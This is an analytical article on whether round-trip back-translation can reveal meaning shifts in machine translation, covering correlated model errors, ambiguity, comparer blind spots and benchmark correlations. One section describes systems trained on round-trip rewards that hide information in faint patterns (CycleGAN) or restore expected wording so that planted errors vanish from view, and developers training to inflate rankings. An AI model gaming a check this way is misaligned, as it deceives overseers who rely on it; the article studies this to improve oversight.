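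Adding more models helps less than one might expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

An obvious precaution is to use a model from a different family (a separate line of related models) for the return translation. Gorbett and colleagues tested the benefit of using different families with 15 open models and simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the example above, that drop in correlation would reduce the share of forward errors hidden by the round trip from 57 to 44 per cent.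 The gain in their own data was smaller. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families, and with another kind of classifier the difference was reversed. The models erred often enough that about half of the joint errors were due to chance overlap, which pairing different families does not reduce.

None of these figures applies unchanged to translation. There are many more ways to mistranslate a sentence than to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and if two translators both misread the sentence, their errors won't necessarily cancel out. But a single ambiguous word may have only two senses to confuse, and translating it is then much like answering a multiple-choice question.

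The errors that models share are also unlikely to be a random sample. A dropped clause is often an accident of one run, but an association absorbed from training data will recur, and other models trained on similar data may have it too. For example, all eight models in the recipe experiment by Gorovaia and colleagues answered Ukrainian requests in Russian. Shared associations can produce systematic distortion, so a round trip is probably worse at exposing a slant than at exposing scattered errors.

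### Can the shift show in the source language?

Even a perfect return translator cannot express a distinction that the source language leaves out. *SemMT* points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural. Suppose a Chinese report leaves open whether one official took bribes or several did, and the English translation says "officials". A correct return translation uses the same Chinese noun as the original, so it does not show that the English accused more than one official.

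Back-translation can also hide a change in gender. If a Spanish translation of a Basque sentence makes a doctor male, the return translation into Basque is neutral again, and comparing the two Basque texts shows no difference. Formality can be lost in the same way. If the French translation of an English letter addresses a judge with the informal *tu*, the back-translation correctly renders it as "you".

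Connotation is less clear-cut, because most languages can express contempt or approval in some way. But a word can have a different connotation from its usual dictionary equivalent. If the target text uses a faintly hostile word for "crowd" and English has no word with quite the same tone, "crowd" is a defensible back-translation. The overseer then sees a match, even though readers of the target text would understand something closer to "mob".

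A related problem is that a clumsy word-for-word translation can produce a better match than a natural one. Gregório, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards*, describe a first draft that rendered "qualifications" into Portuguese as *qualificações*, although Portuguese speakers would use *habilitações*. The team corrected this before the back-translation. If they hadn't, the back-translator would almost certainly have returned the original word, "qualifications".

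Grammar mistakes can also disappear in back-translation. Burkert and colleagues give a Finnish sentence with the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but its English equivalent, "We were supposed to go to Thailand", shows no error. Crone and colleagues warn that German errors in noun gender and verb form may not show up when the text is translated back into English. Such mistakes usually harm fluency rather than adequacy, and any native speaker can find them without seeing the source.

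Ambiguity in the source text can hide a much more serious change. In the invented sentence "The police stopped the protesters with batons", either side may have had the batons. If the target language requires a choice, a translator might write that the protesters had them. A back-translator could then correctly produce the original English sentence, even though readers of the translation would be told that the protesters were armed.

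Burkert and colleagues exclude intentionally ambiguous sentences from their benchmark, along with wordplay that depends on English sounds and "garden-path" sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong reading. They argue that a translation has to settle on one reading, so every model gets low scores and the items don't separate good models from bad ones. By contrast, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) includes a set of idioms, words with several senses, shifts of register and garden-path sentences. Models differed widely on it: Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 80 points on the MQM scale in 86.7 per cent of cases, and the next best model in 71.9 per cent. Because the set mixes garden-path sentences with easier material, this doesn't refute the case for excluding garden-path sentences from a ranking. But an overseer looking for a hidden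 distortion should include ambiguous sentences, because they give a translator the most room to choose which meaning to convey.

### Does the comparer notice?

A change in meaning may appear in the back-translation and still go unnoticed. In Oksanen's test, many differences were as small as "should" in place of "must". Oksanen compared two automatic ways of spotting them. The first was a set of rules that looked for particular words and numbers. The second used Clef, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer, to judge whether the two English texts said the same thing.

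Oksanen then judged 117 of the back-translations without knowing which system had produced them or what the automatic methods had decided. The rules agreed with these judgements in 85 per cent of cases and Clef in 66 per cent. For weakened obligations, Clef agreed in only 44 per cent, because it treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent. The two words often are equivalent in conversation, but in a safety manual the difference determines whether the operator has to do something.

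Instructions to the person or model comparing the texts can create the same gap. Burkert and colleagues tell their LLM judges not to penalise differences in wording, register or style when the meaning survives. This makes sense in a test of translation quality, where a good paraphrase should not lose points. But some of the differences the judges are told to ignore might reveal a slanted translation.

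Their judges did notice one small kind of shift. The benchmark's most revealing sentences involve two people of the same sex, where the reader has to work out who did what. Models tended to keep the events but leave out who acted, so that "she dismissed his concerns" became "the concerns were dismissed". For nearly every sentence in the benchmark, the judges had a written statement of the meaning that had to be preserved to help them. An overseer reading an ordinary document would have to decide without such a statement that the missing actor matters.

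Numerical similarity scores can also be wrong. Crone and colleagues give the example of a wrestler who "vacated" a title. In the German translation he, in effect, "left" it, and the back-translation also used "left". Human raters gave the German 12.7 points out of 100, but the similarity score was above average. In another case, the similarity score was more accurate than the raters. A sentence about Lakota religious beliefs before 1890 became a German sentence that did little but repeat the name "Wakan Tanka". The raters gave it 87 points, but the back-translation was also nonsense, and the similarity score was very low.

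A language model doing the comparison may also favour text from models like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. This bias may be weaker when the judge only has to compare two English sentences. Burkert and colleagues found that the judges raised the scores of models from their own company by an average of 0.025 points on a five-point scale, too little to affect the ranking.

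A comparer can also be right that nothing has changed and still pass a faulty text, because a match doesn't show that the source was correct. In a study by Gregório and colleagues, two translators who had not seen the English original translated the Portuguese version back into English, and a committee found no discrepancies between their versions and the original. Ten experts then read the Portuguese beside the English and marked 14 of the 44 items for attention. Some of their complaints were about the English. One item described the detection of a disease that would never have caused problems, but called it "lead time bias" instead of "overdiagnosis bias". The translators had carried the mistake into Portuguese and back.

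### Was the system trained to pass?

If a developer rewards a system for returning the original text, the system may get better at returning it without getting better at translating. In 2016, He and colleagues introduced dual learning, in which one model translates a sentence and another translates it back. Both models earn a reward when the second recovers the original, and a further reward if the translation reads naturally. In their tests, the method improved translation by models that had already learned from human translations. But the reward doesn't directly require the translation to mean the same as the original. A fluent sentence with a different meaning can also earn it, as long as the second model can recover the original from that sentence.

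Two other early experiments produced failures of this kind. In 2017, Chu and colleagues reported on CycleGAN, an image system trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. The maps contained faint patterns, practically invisible to people, which the system used to reconstruct details of the photograph that the map did not appear to show. In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, rewarding both for the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English drifted from normal usage. Both experiments used systems much simpler than current language models. They show that training a system on its final output can damage the intermediate output, but not that any translation service has this fault.

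A manufacturer might reasonably train a return translator on its own manuals to make it better with technical terms. Oksanen recently studied this more ordinary kind of training, using 198,030 pairs of passages from ten manuals and rewarding the model for reproducing the English version. Oksanen then repeated the test with planted errors on two other manuals.

| Planted error | Visible before training (%) | Visible after training (%) |
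|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70 | 60 |
| Weakened obligation | 94 | 30 |
| Removed negation | 85 | 66 |

One English sentence reads "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The altered Estonian version changed "must" to "should". After training, the model translated this back as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." This looks like a genuine back-translation because its wording differs from the original, but it restores "must" and so hides the planted error. In Oksanen's own blind check of weakened obligations, the error was visible in all nine back-translations before training and in none of nine afterwards.

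The training data explain much of this. Where the English manuals had "must", the other language often used an imperative or some other form, and in 40 per cent of such pairs a literal back-translation would have contained no obligation. The model therefore learned that English manuals use "must" whatever the wording in the other language. The effect was strongest in passages similar to the training text but also appeared in new ones. Longer training made it worse, and in the most heavily trained versions only 17 per cent of weakened obligations remained visible in the back-translation.

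On passages unlike anything in the training manuals, the share of back-translations that Clef judged to have the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5 per cent before training to 67.8 per cent afterwards. The usual quality scores did not show this decline, and the COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9.

Oksanen also trained the same base model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. That version detected 91 per cent of the planted errors, against 19 per cent before training. The two versions differed in training data as well as task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A likely explanation is that one was rewarded for restoring the expected English and the other for reporting departures from it. The study covers one small model and one manufacturer's manuals, and other models may be less affected.

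Public rankings give developers a motive to train for round trips. Burkert and colleagues keep their test sentences private so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer could still train on round trips of other sentences, which might raise a model's score without making its translations more faithful. An overseer usually cannot find out whether this has happened. Using a return translator from a separate developer reduces the risk, because two systems that have not trained together have had no chance to develop a private code, though they can still share errors.

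### How much a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how often the check catches shifts in meaning and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 translated sentences (5 per cent) contain a shift. Suppose also that the back-translation exposes 60 per cent of the shifts, that the comparer notices 80 per cent of those, and that the comparer flags 15 per cent of the faithful sentences, for instance because the back-translator garbled them. The right-hand column below shows the results if shared errors reduce exposure to 20 per cent.

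| | 60% of shifts exposed | 20% of shifts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted sentences flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Faithful sentences flagged | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Flags that are real | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Shifted sentences that pass | 260 | 420 |
| All sentences that pass | 8,335 | 8,495 |
| Passed sentences that are still shifted | 3.1% | 4.9% |

In the better case, a pass lowers the chance of a shift from 5 to 3.1 per cent. That is a real gain, though probably smaller than most people would expect from two matching texts. In the worse case, the comparer flags 16 per cent of the shifted sentences and 15 per cent of the faithful ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random, so a pass lowers the chance of a shift only to 4.9 per cent.

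The general formula for the last row is

*s*(1 − *en*) / [*s*(1 − *en*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)],

where *s* is the share of sentences with a shift, *e* the share of shifts that the return translation exposes, *n* the share of those that the comparer notices, and *f* the false-alarm rate. The formula leaves out lucky flags, where the comparer objects to a shifted sentence for some unrelated reason. If these occurred at the false-alarm rate too, the two results would be 2.7 and 4.2 per cent.

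Oksanen's figures for weakened obligations can go into the same formula. The rules flagged 24 per cent of unaltered passages before training and 17 per cent afterwards, so a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent is not pessimistic. If one passage in twenty had a weakened obligation, a pass would reduce the chance of one to 0.4 per cent with the untrained return translator, but only to 4.3 per cent with the trained one. The overseer would read plausible English in both cases and could not tell from it which figure applied.

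*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on errors that language models actually made. It used 3,000 English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and compared the returned Pali with the original. Reviewing the 20 per cent of translations with the worst matches would have found 139 major errors, which was 67.1 per cent of the major errors in the sample and 23.2 per cent of the translations reviewed. That leaves about 68 major errors among the other 2,400 translations, a rate of 2.8 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent in the whole sample.

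So the check was useful, cutting the rate of major errors among the passed translations by more than half. However, the sample contained unusually many risky passages, which made the errors easier to rank, and the figures cover only major errors. A score that needed no back-translation did slightly better. It combined the novelty of the source passage with a comparison against other translations, and it found 147 major errors, 128 of which the back-translation check had also found.

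A second return translation would help if its errors were independent of those in the first. In the example with 60 per cent exposure, a sentence that passed two independent checks would have a 1.9 per cent chance of containing a shift. If both return translators repaired the same sentences, the second pass would add nothing. Repeated checks tend to expose scattered errors, but they can miss a systematic distortion every time if all the translators share it.

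## How well round-trip scores track translation quality

Translation researchers have long argued over whether round-trip scores can rank translation systems, a more modest use than checking individual sentences. A developer comparing a dozen systems doesn't need to trust the score for any one sentence, as long as the averages over thousands of sentences put the systems in the right order. Most studies therefore report a correlation between round-trip scores and some other measure of quality. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, 0 means one doesn't help predict the other, and a negative value means better systems tend to get worse round-trip scores.

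### Comparing the original with the returned text

Much of the dispute is about how to compare the two English texts. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives an example in which a system translated "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" into German, and the sentence came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately", with its meaning intact. A faulty round trip could instead return "We know it will change students' behaviour instantly", which means the opposite.

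BLEU measures how many word sequences of the returned text also occur in the original. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of its single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that do, then

BLEU = *b* (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *b* is a penalty for returned texts that are shorter than the original. It is 1 here, since neither returned sentence is shorter. Leaving punctuation aside, the faulty sentence shares seven of its eight words with the original, five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and one of its five four-word sequences. That gives 0.5, usually written as 50. The faithful sentence shares four of its ten words, one pair and nothing longer, so it gets 0. Researchers who score single sentences usually smooth the formula to avoid such zeros. Moon and colleagues' smoothed version gave the faithful sentence 14.99, which put it 1,947th among 1,997 sentences.

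chrF does the same with sequences of one to six characters, so "student" earns some credit for resembling "students'". It averages the share of the returned text's sequences that occur in the original (*P*) and the share of the original's sequences that occur in the returned text (*R*). The usual version combines them as 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), which gives more weight to *R*. By this formula the faithful sentence gets 50 and the faulty one 85.

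Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings instead of spellings. A neural model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and has learned to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *A* and *B*,

cos = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|),

which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Crone and colleagues illustrate the advantage with "the phone is broken" and "this iphone is smashed". Counting the words that carry content gives the lists (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), whose cosine is 0. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, gives the pair 0.505.

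Moon and colleagues used two measures of this kind. SBERT compares one list of numbers per sentence, while BERTScore compares lists for individual words and parts of words, giving more weight to rare ones. The faithful sentence scored 98.07 out of 100 on SBERT and 97.04 on BERTScore, but ranked only 1,001st and 1,033rd among the 1,997 sentences. When a mid-ranked sentence scores 98, small changes of meaning are hard to detect from the scores.

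An LLM judge can instead read both texts and list the errors. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* introduced a benchmark in April 2026, Lost in Translation, that does this using the MQM scheme. Each text starts with 100 points and loses 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major error, such as a mistranslation that alters the meaning, and 25 for each critical error, such as a complete loss of meaning or an invented passage. The faithful sentence would score 100, or 99 if the judge marked the American spelling as a minor error. The reversed sentence would score 95 if the judge rated the error as major and 75 if critical.

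| Measure | "…it will not change student behavior immediately" (faithful) | "…it will change students' behaviour instantly" (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0, or 14.99 when smoothed | 50 |
| chrF | 50 | 85 |
| SBERT similarity | 98.07 | not measured |
| MQM points | 99 or 100 | 95 or 75 |

Both word-overlap measures score the sentence with the opposite meaning higher. The LLM judge ranks the two sentences correctly, but the benchmark's pass mark is 80 points, so whether the reversed sentence passes depends on a single severity rating. A text with four major errors passes.

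### The negative results

The early studies used word overlap. In 2005, Somers used BLEU and a related measure to score forward translations against human reference translations and round trips against the original texts. The two sets of scores should have agreed if round trips were a good guide, but they agreed poorly, and he advised against the method. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts tried to improve it by using several translation engines, so that the faults of any one return translator would matter less. They too concluded that round trips were a bad way to measure translation quality.

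The table above suggests a reason to doubt these verdicts. A good return translation that uses different words from the original gets a low BLEU score, so the measure may have failed even where the round trip worked. According to Crone and colleagues, Somers himself acknowledged that he had relied heavily on the two overlap measures and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings of the texts' intelligibility.

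In 2010, Aiken and Park had people rate both one-way and round-trip translations, and found a significant positive correlation between the two sets of ratings. This weakened the case against round trips, but statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation could still be too weak to rely on for a given text.

### Whole systems and single sentences

Moon and colleagues asked whether embeddings could replace the human raters. Their main test used 22 English–German systems from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition whose organisers collect human ratings. They translated every system's German back into English with eight different return translators, averaged the similarity scores for each system, and correlated the averages with the human ratings. Four of the eight return translators show the pattern:

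| Return translator | Its own quality (BLEU) | Correlation using BLEU | Using chrF | Using SBERT | Using BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 46.96 | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| Microsoft | 42.68 | 0.845 | 0.877 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Facebook | 42.17 | 0.788 | 0.865 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| A large model saved early in its training | 31.30 | 0.509 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.789 |

The embedding measures did better with every return translator, and SBERT did almost as well even with a poor one. Facebook's and Microsoft's return translators were about equally good, yet Microsoft's gave higher correlations on all four measures. Moon and colleagues suspect that the return translators trained on the competition's own data repaired faulty translations. In their example, a translation shortened "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and the return translation restored the full name. Such repairs would make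 bad systems look more like good ones, and the average BERTScores were in fact closer together with Facebook's return translator than with Microsoft's. Repairs that can hide an error in one sentence may therefore also make systems harder to rank, though the effect here was slight.

English–German was one of the best cases. Across eight languages into which systems translated English, round-trip scores computed with BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.654, ranging from 0.071 for Chinese to 0.966 for Kazakh. With BLEU, the average correlation was 0.221, and the correlation for Czech was −0.625. Comparing translations with a human reference using BLEU gave an average correlation of 0.907, so anyone who can afford reference translations is better off using them, even with a crude measure. Round trips may still be useful without them, because YiSi-2, then among the best published measures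 that needed no reference, averaged only 0.439.

Crone and colleagues used nearly the same method on the same pair of languages and found almost no correlation. They compared the round-trip scores of 7,000 single sentences with professional translators' ratings. The correlation was 0.05 when the round trip was scored with BLEU, 0.08 with chrF, 0.07 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.10 with a larger embedding model.

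The main reason that one study found 0.95 and the other 0.07 is probably that Moon and colleagues compared whole systems, whereas Crone and colleagues compared single sentences. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that systems typically differ in real quality by 1 point and that the round-trip score of one sentence is typically off by 10 points. If each system translates a single sentence, the correlation between score and quality is

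1 / √(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.10.

If each translates 2,000 sentences, the random errors largely average out. The typical error of a system's mean score falls to 10/√2,000, or about 0.22, and the correlation rises to

1 / √(1 + 0.22²) ≈ 0.98.

The same noisy measure can therefore rank systems almost perfectly but be nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a single sentence. The calculation leaves out other differences between the studies, such as the human ratings, which Crone and colleagues sometimes found less convincing than their own scores.

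### Words copied from the source

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, offer a different explanation for the early failures. Older statistical systems copied any word they could not translate into the output. Their example is a German translation that still contains the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech". Both words lower the score when the output is compared with a proper German translation, but the round trip returns them unchanged. A better system that translates "Biotech" as *Biotechnologie* gets back "Biotechnology", so it scores lower on the round trip than the system that copied the word.

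To test this, Zhuo and colleagues built older-style statistical translation systems for six language directions and ran them with unknown words either copied or dropped. The correlation between round-trip BLEU and ordinary BLEU against a reference was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they dropped them.

The complete reversal is striking, but the results are less consistent on Kendall's τ, which measures only whether two measures rank systems in the same order. It ranged from −0.40 to 0.20 with copying and from 0.20 to 1.00 without it. For German–English without copying, the linear correlation was 1.00 but τ was only 0.20. This usually means that one or two extreme systems produce the high correlation while the rest are ranked inconsistently. The experiment is good evidence that copying spoiled the early results, but weaker evidence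 that round-trip scores rank similar systems correctly once the copying stops.

Modern systems copy less. In the German translations, the old systems copied 21 per cent of the words in an average sentence and a neural system copied 10 per cent, most of them names that are the same in both languages. Zhuo and colleagues went on to predict a neural system's ordinary score from its round-trip scores. Where *S*₁ is the score for round trips that start in the source language and *S*₂ the score for those that start in the target language, the prediction is

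*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *c*,

with *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* fitted to examples. For the system that had supplied the examples, predicted and actual BLEU correlated at 0.94 and differed by 1.8 points on average. For Google Translate, which had supplied none, the correlation was 0.93 and the average difference 4.1 points.

A harder test used news from the 2020 WMT competition, with five systems in each of ten language directions. Round trips that started in the target language gave an average correlation of 0.86, but those that started in the source language gave only 0.58. Where the source was English, the figures were 0.59 for German, 0.40 for Russian, 0.25 for Czech and 0.19 for Chinese. This is the direction that matters to an overseer who reads only English, since the text to be checked starts in English. Correlations over five systems are very uncertain, and the low ones could partly be due to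 chance. All these predictions are also of an automatic score, so even a perfect prediction of BLEU would miss any change of meaning that BLEU misses.

When Zhuo and colleagues compared round-trip scores with human ratings of single sentences, the correlations fell to 0.44 for English–German and 0.22 for Chinese–English. A quality-estimation model that used the source and target texts directly reached 0.64 and 0.47. Adding the round-trip scores to that model raised these to 0.67 and 0.48, so the scores contributed a little information that the model lacked.

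A developer could still use copying to cheat. Zhuo and colleagues tested this by adding two copying systems to a contest with five honest ones. When they ranked the systems by round trips through each system's own return translator, the copying systems went undetected in all four language directions tested, and the ranking correlated at −0.40 with the true order. They then sent every system's output through every competitor's return translator and averaged the results, which exposed both copying systems each time and raised the correlation to 0.92. With only the five honest systems, averaging did slightly worse than the simple method (0.52 against 0.58), although it had helped with three or four systems. The experiment supports using other developers' return translators, at least against a system that passes the check with a trick its competitors don't use.

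### A correlation of 0.94 with user ratings

Researchers have revived round-trip translation to test language models. Lost in Translation consists of 200 English texts, including research abstracts, informal messages and passages whose meaning depends on what the speaker leaves unsaid. A model translates each text through eight chains of four languages, which makes 1,600 samples. One chain runs from English through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and back to English.

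Translating through a chain of languages makes it harder for one kind of error to cancel out. If a model wrongly pairs an English word with a Swahili one, it can't undo the mistake by reversing the pair, because the text returns to English from Amharic. But errors accumulate over the five translations, and a poor result doesn't show which language caused it.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip results and ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The figure comes from ordinary round trips between English and one other language, not from the chains. It covers seven widely used languages, including Chinese, French and Russian, and ranks six configurations: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, each with and without an extended reasoning mode.

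With so few, it is easy to work out what 0.94 means. If *d* is the difference between a configuration's places in the two rankings, the rank correlation of *n* configurations is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models. Of the 720 possible orders, six match at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result about once in 120 tries, and the agreement is probably real. How strong it would be for other models is much less clear, since the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.55 to 0.99. The paper presents its correlations as a contrast with other benchmarks, not as standalone tests, and the contrast is large. A set of translated mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.09 with the same user ratings, and a set of regional knowledge questions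 had one of −0.26.

Users who vote for the better of two answers in Japanese usually have no source text to compare them with. A model may please these users by writing good Japanese, and models that write good Japanese may also do well on round trips. That makes the round trip a sensible test of general ability in a language. It is indirect evidence about faithful translation, and it can't show whether a particular document was translated faithfully.

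### Have modern models answered the old criticisms?

The same paper tests the classical objections with a separate set of 60 sentences, twelve for each of five difficulties, such as idioms and abstract uses of physical words ("a heavy decision"). Sending them through the same eight chains gave 480 samples. The models did worse on this set than on the main benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reached the pass mark of 80 MQM points in 71.0 per cent of cases, compared with 86.7 per cent on the main benchmark, and the average model fell from about 53 to 41 per cent. But the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets across 22 models. The paper concludes that round trips with modern models largely overcome the old criticisms.

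The correlation doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Both rankings come from round trips, and the judge scored both without seeing any of the intermediate texts. If every model's return translation masked a third of its errors in both the easy and hard sets, the two rankings would agree just as well. The result shows that round-trip scores are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong about translation quality.

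The paper's more relevant evidence on silent repair comes from an inspection by hand. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often translated it back into equally awkward English, because they followed the instruction to translate faithfully. The paper doesn't report how often they repaired a text instead. Oksanen found similar behavior in a much smaller model, which brought most planted errors back into English until it was trained on the manufacturer's own manuals, after which its back-translations hid them.

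Awkward wording in a translation is a clue that something is wrong, and a faithful return translation can preserve that awkwardness. An error that the model makes in both directions leaves no such clue. Burkert and colleagues cite the results from Lost in Translation in support of their own benchmark, M-GATE, but still say that they cannot exclude success by luck or by errors that cancel. Their position is better supported. Scoring with embeddings and LLM judges has stopped paraphrases from being unfairly penalized, and modern systems copy fewer words, but nobody in this dispute has shown how often cancelling errors occur in the output of current models.

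### What the linguists checked

M-GATE has the most careful check of its scoring. Burkert and colleagues, who work for a unit of the language company RWS, published it in August 2026. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score each round trip from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages their scores. To see whether people would agree, the researchers had three professional linguists score 300 of the round trips under the same instructions, without seeing the models' scores or one another's. These round trips covered 12 languages, from German to Dzongkha.

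The average of the models' scores correlated with the average of the linguists' scores at 0.78 (95 per cent interval 0.72 to 0.82). Pairs of linguists correlated at about 0.71, and a single model with a single linguist at about 0.65. The models were 0.21 points stricter on average, and for a typical sentence the two averages differed by 0.69 points. This is good agreement for a task on which experts disagree, but it is less reassuring for someone who cares about one sentence, because 0.69 points is most of the distance between "fully preserved" and "minor loss".

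The 300 round trips included equal numbers of bad, poor, fair and good ones according to the models' scores. For a correlation, this is probably a less stringent test than everyday use, in which most round trips score near the top, though Burkert and colleagues call it more stringent. Raters can easily agree that a garbled sentence is worse than a perfect one, so including many garbled sentences tends to raise the correlation. The best models return nearly perfect sentences, which vary less in quality, so the correlation among those would probably be lower.

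The linguists were native English speakers who saw the original sentence, the returned sentence and, for most items, a note on the meaning that had to be preserved. They never saw the forward translation. The 0.78 correlation therefore shows that the models compare two English sentences much as people do, but not that a good score goes with a good forward translation. If a Khmer translation had changed who was accused and the return translation had changed it back, the linguists and the models would all have given it a 5, which would have raised the correlation.

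Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that round trips can miss a phrase copied too literally from English, because it comes back as good English, while a reader who knew the language might spot it. They have kept all the intermediate translations, so bilingual reviewers could score a sample of them without seeing the round trips. Correlating those scores with the round-trip scores would provide the missing evidence of how well round-trip scores track translation quality.

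### Ranking systems and catching a slant

Even if this evidence showed that round trips rank translation models exactly as bilingual experts would, an overseer worried about slanted translation would learn little from the ranking. Suppose three systems each translate 1,000 criticisms of a government. System A softens 20 and sharpens 20, B softens 40, and C softens ten. Assume that every round trip exposes these changes and that an LLM judge marks each one as a major error under MQM. Systems A and B both average 99.8 points and C averages 99.95, so the ranking puts C first and can't separate A from B, though only A's changes are balanced. If the benchmark reports only the share of sentences that reach 80 points, all three get 100 per cent, because one major error leaves a sentence with 95.

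The result is similar on M-GATE's scale. If the judges deducted one point from each softened sentence for lost nuance, B's average would fall by 0.04. That is not much more than the 0.025 points by which the judges favoured models from their own companies. Burkert and colleagues consider this favouritism too small to matter, and they are right about rankings, since the four strong models they used for calibration were spread over 0.18 points on the full set of sentences. But an overseer may be looking for a bias that is too small to matter in a ranking.

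A slant that all the systems share is even harder to find. Adding the same amount to every system's score, or subtracting it, leaves a correlation unchanged. Burkert and colleagues use this fact to explain why their judges' strictness does no harm. For the same reason, twelve systems could all soften criticism of the same government to the same degree while the round-trip ranking still matched the experts' ranking perfectly.

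Round-trip scores also depend on which sentences are tested. M-GATE uses sentences chosen for linguistic difficulty rather than political sensitivity, so a model that mistranslates only sentences about one country's police could still get a perfect score.

Under the rubric, judges are also meant to overlook wording, register and style, which often carry framing, so they may reasonably give a 5 to a returned sentence that has "mob" where the original had "crowd". They are meant to protect implied meaning, and the notes on what must survive help them do this. One sample sentence begins "I'm not saying he lied, but" and goes on to suggest that he did. A returned version that keeps the denial but loses the suggestion gets a 3. An overseer's documents come without notes on what must survive.

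Even so, M-GATE revealed one change that matters considerably for framing. The first version of the benchmark was too easy, with four strong models all averaging between 4.4 and 4.6, so Burkert and colleagues tested 133 new sentences in seven languages. Most of the expected difficulties caused little trouble. Numbers, dates, idioms, counterfactuals and modal force (the difference between "must" and "may") nearly always survived. The judges may have been lenient about modal force, since the automatic judge in Oksanen's study often accepted "should" for "must".

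The models differed in their tendency to delete agents in passages about two people of the same sex. The researchers had also suspected that models would split one person's actions between two people, but the models did not tend to do this. The finding concerns which sentences best revealed differences between models, so it does not estimate how often agents disappear from ordinary translations. It held across both well-resourced and less-resourced intermediate languages. In the finished benchmark, too, sentences with unstated or indirect meaning scored lowest, averaging 0.62 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for the simple control sentences.

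Round trips can therefore expose a missing agent, and a tester could use them to look for a slant rather than to produce a ranking. The test would need matched sentences, such as "The police attacked the protesters" and "The protesters attacked the police", and a record of which agents disappear. If, in 200 such pairs, the agent vanished only from the sentence about violent police 18 times and only from the sentence about violent protesters 4 times, McNemar's statistic would be (18 − 4)² / 22, or about 8.9, well above the threshold of 3.84. Ordinary noise in the return translation should affect both sentences in a pair equally, so it can't easily produce such a difference. However, a return translator with the same slant as the forward translator could produce it on its own, and one that habitually restored the police as the agent could hide it. If the test finds a difference like this one,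 a bilingual reader needs to examine only the 22 pairs to learn whether the agents disappeared in the forward or the return translation.

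## Whether a back-translation helps someone who reads one language

Overseers have to decide whether to use a translation or send it to someone who reads both languages. A back-translation helps if it leads them to accept more of the good translations and reject more of the bad ones, but not if it only makes them more trusting or more suspicious of all translations.

People who can't read the source language are bad at noticing translation errors without help. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum short Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two pictures matched each message. Visitors who knew no Spanish failed to notice errors of any kind, even clumsy English such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors often relied on the translations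 because they had no way to judge them, not because they thought they were correct.

### Errors in translated discharge instructions

Much of the research on this decision concerns the written instructions emergency departments give to patients going home. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of these instructions (647 sentences) into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians compared that English with the original. They judged 92 per cent of the Spanish sentences and 81 per cent of the Chinese ones accurate, while 2 per cent of the Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of the Chinese ones contained errors that could cause significant harm.

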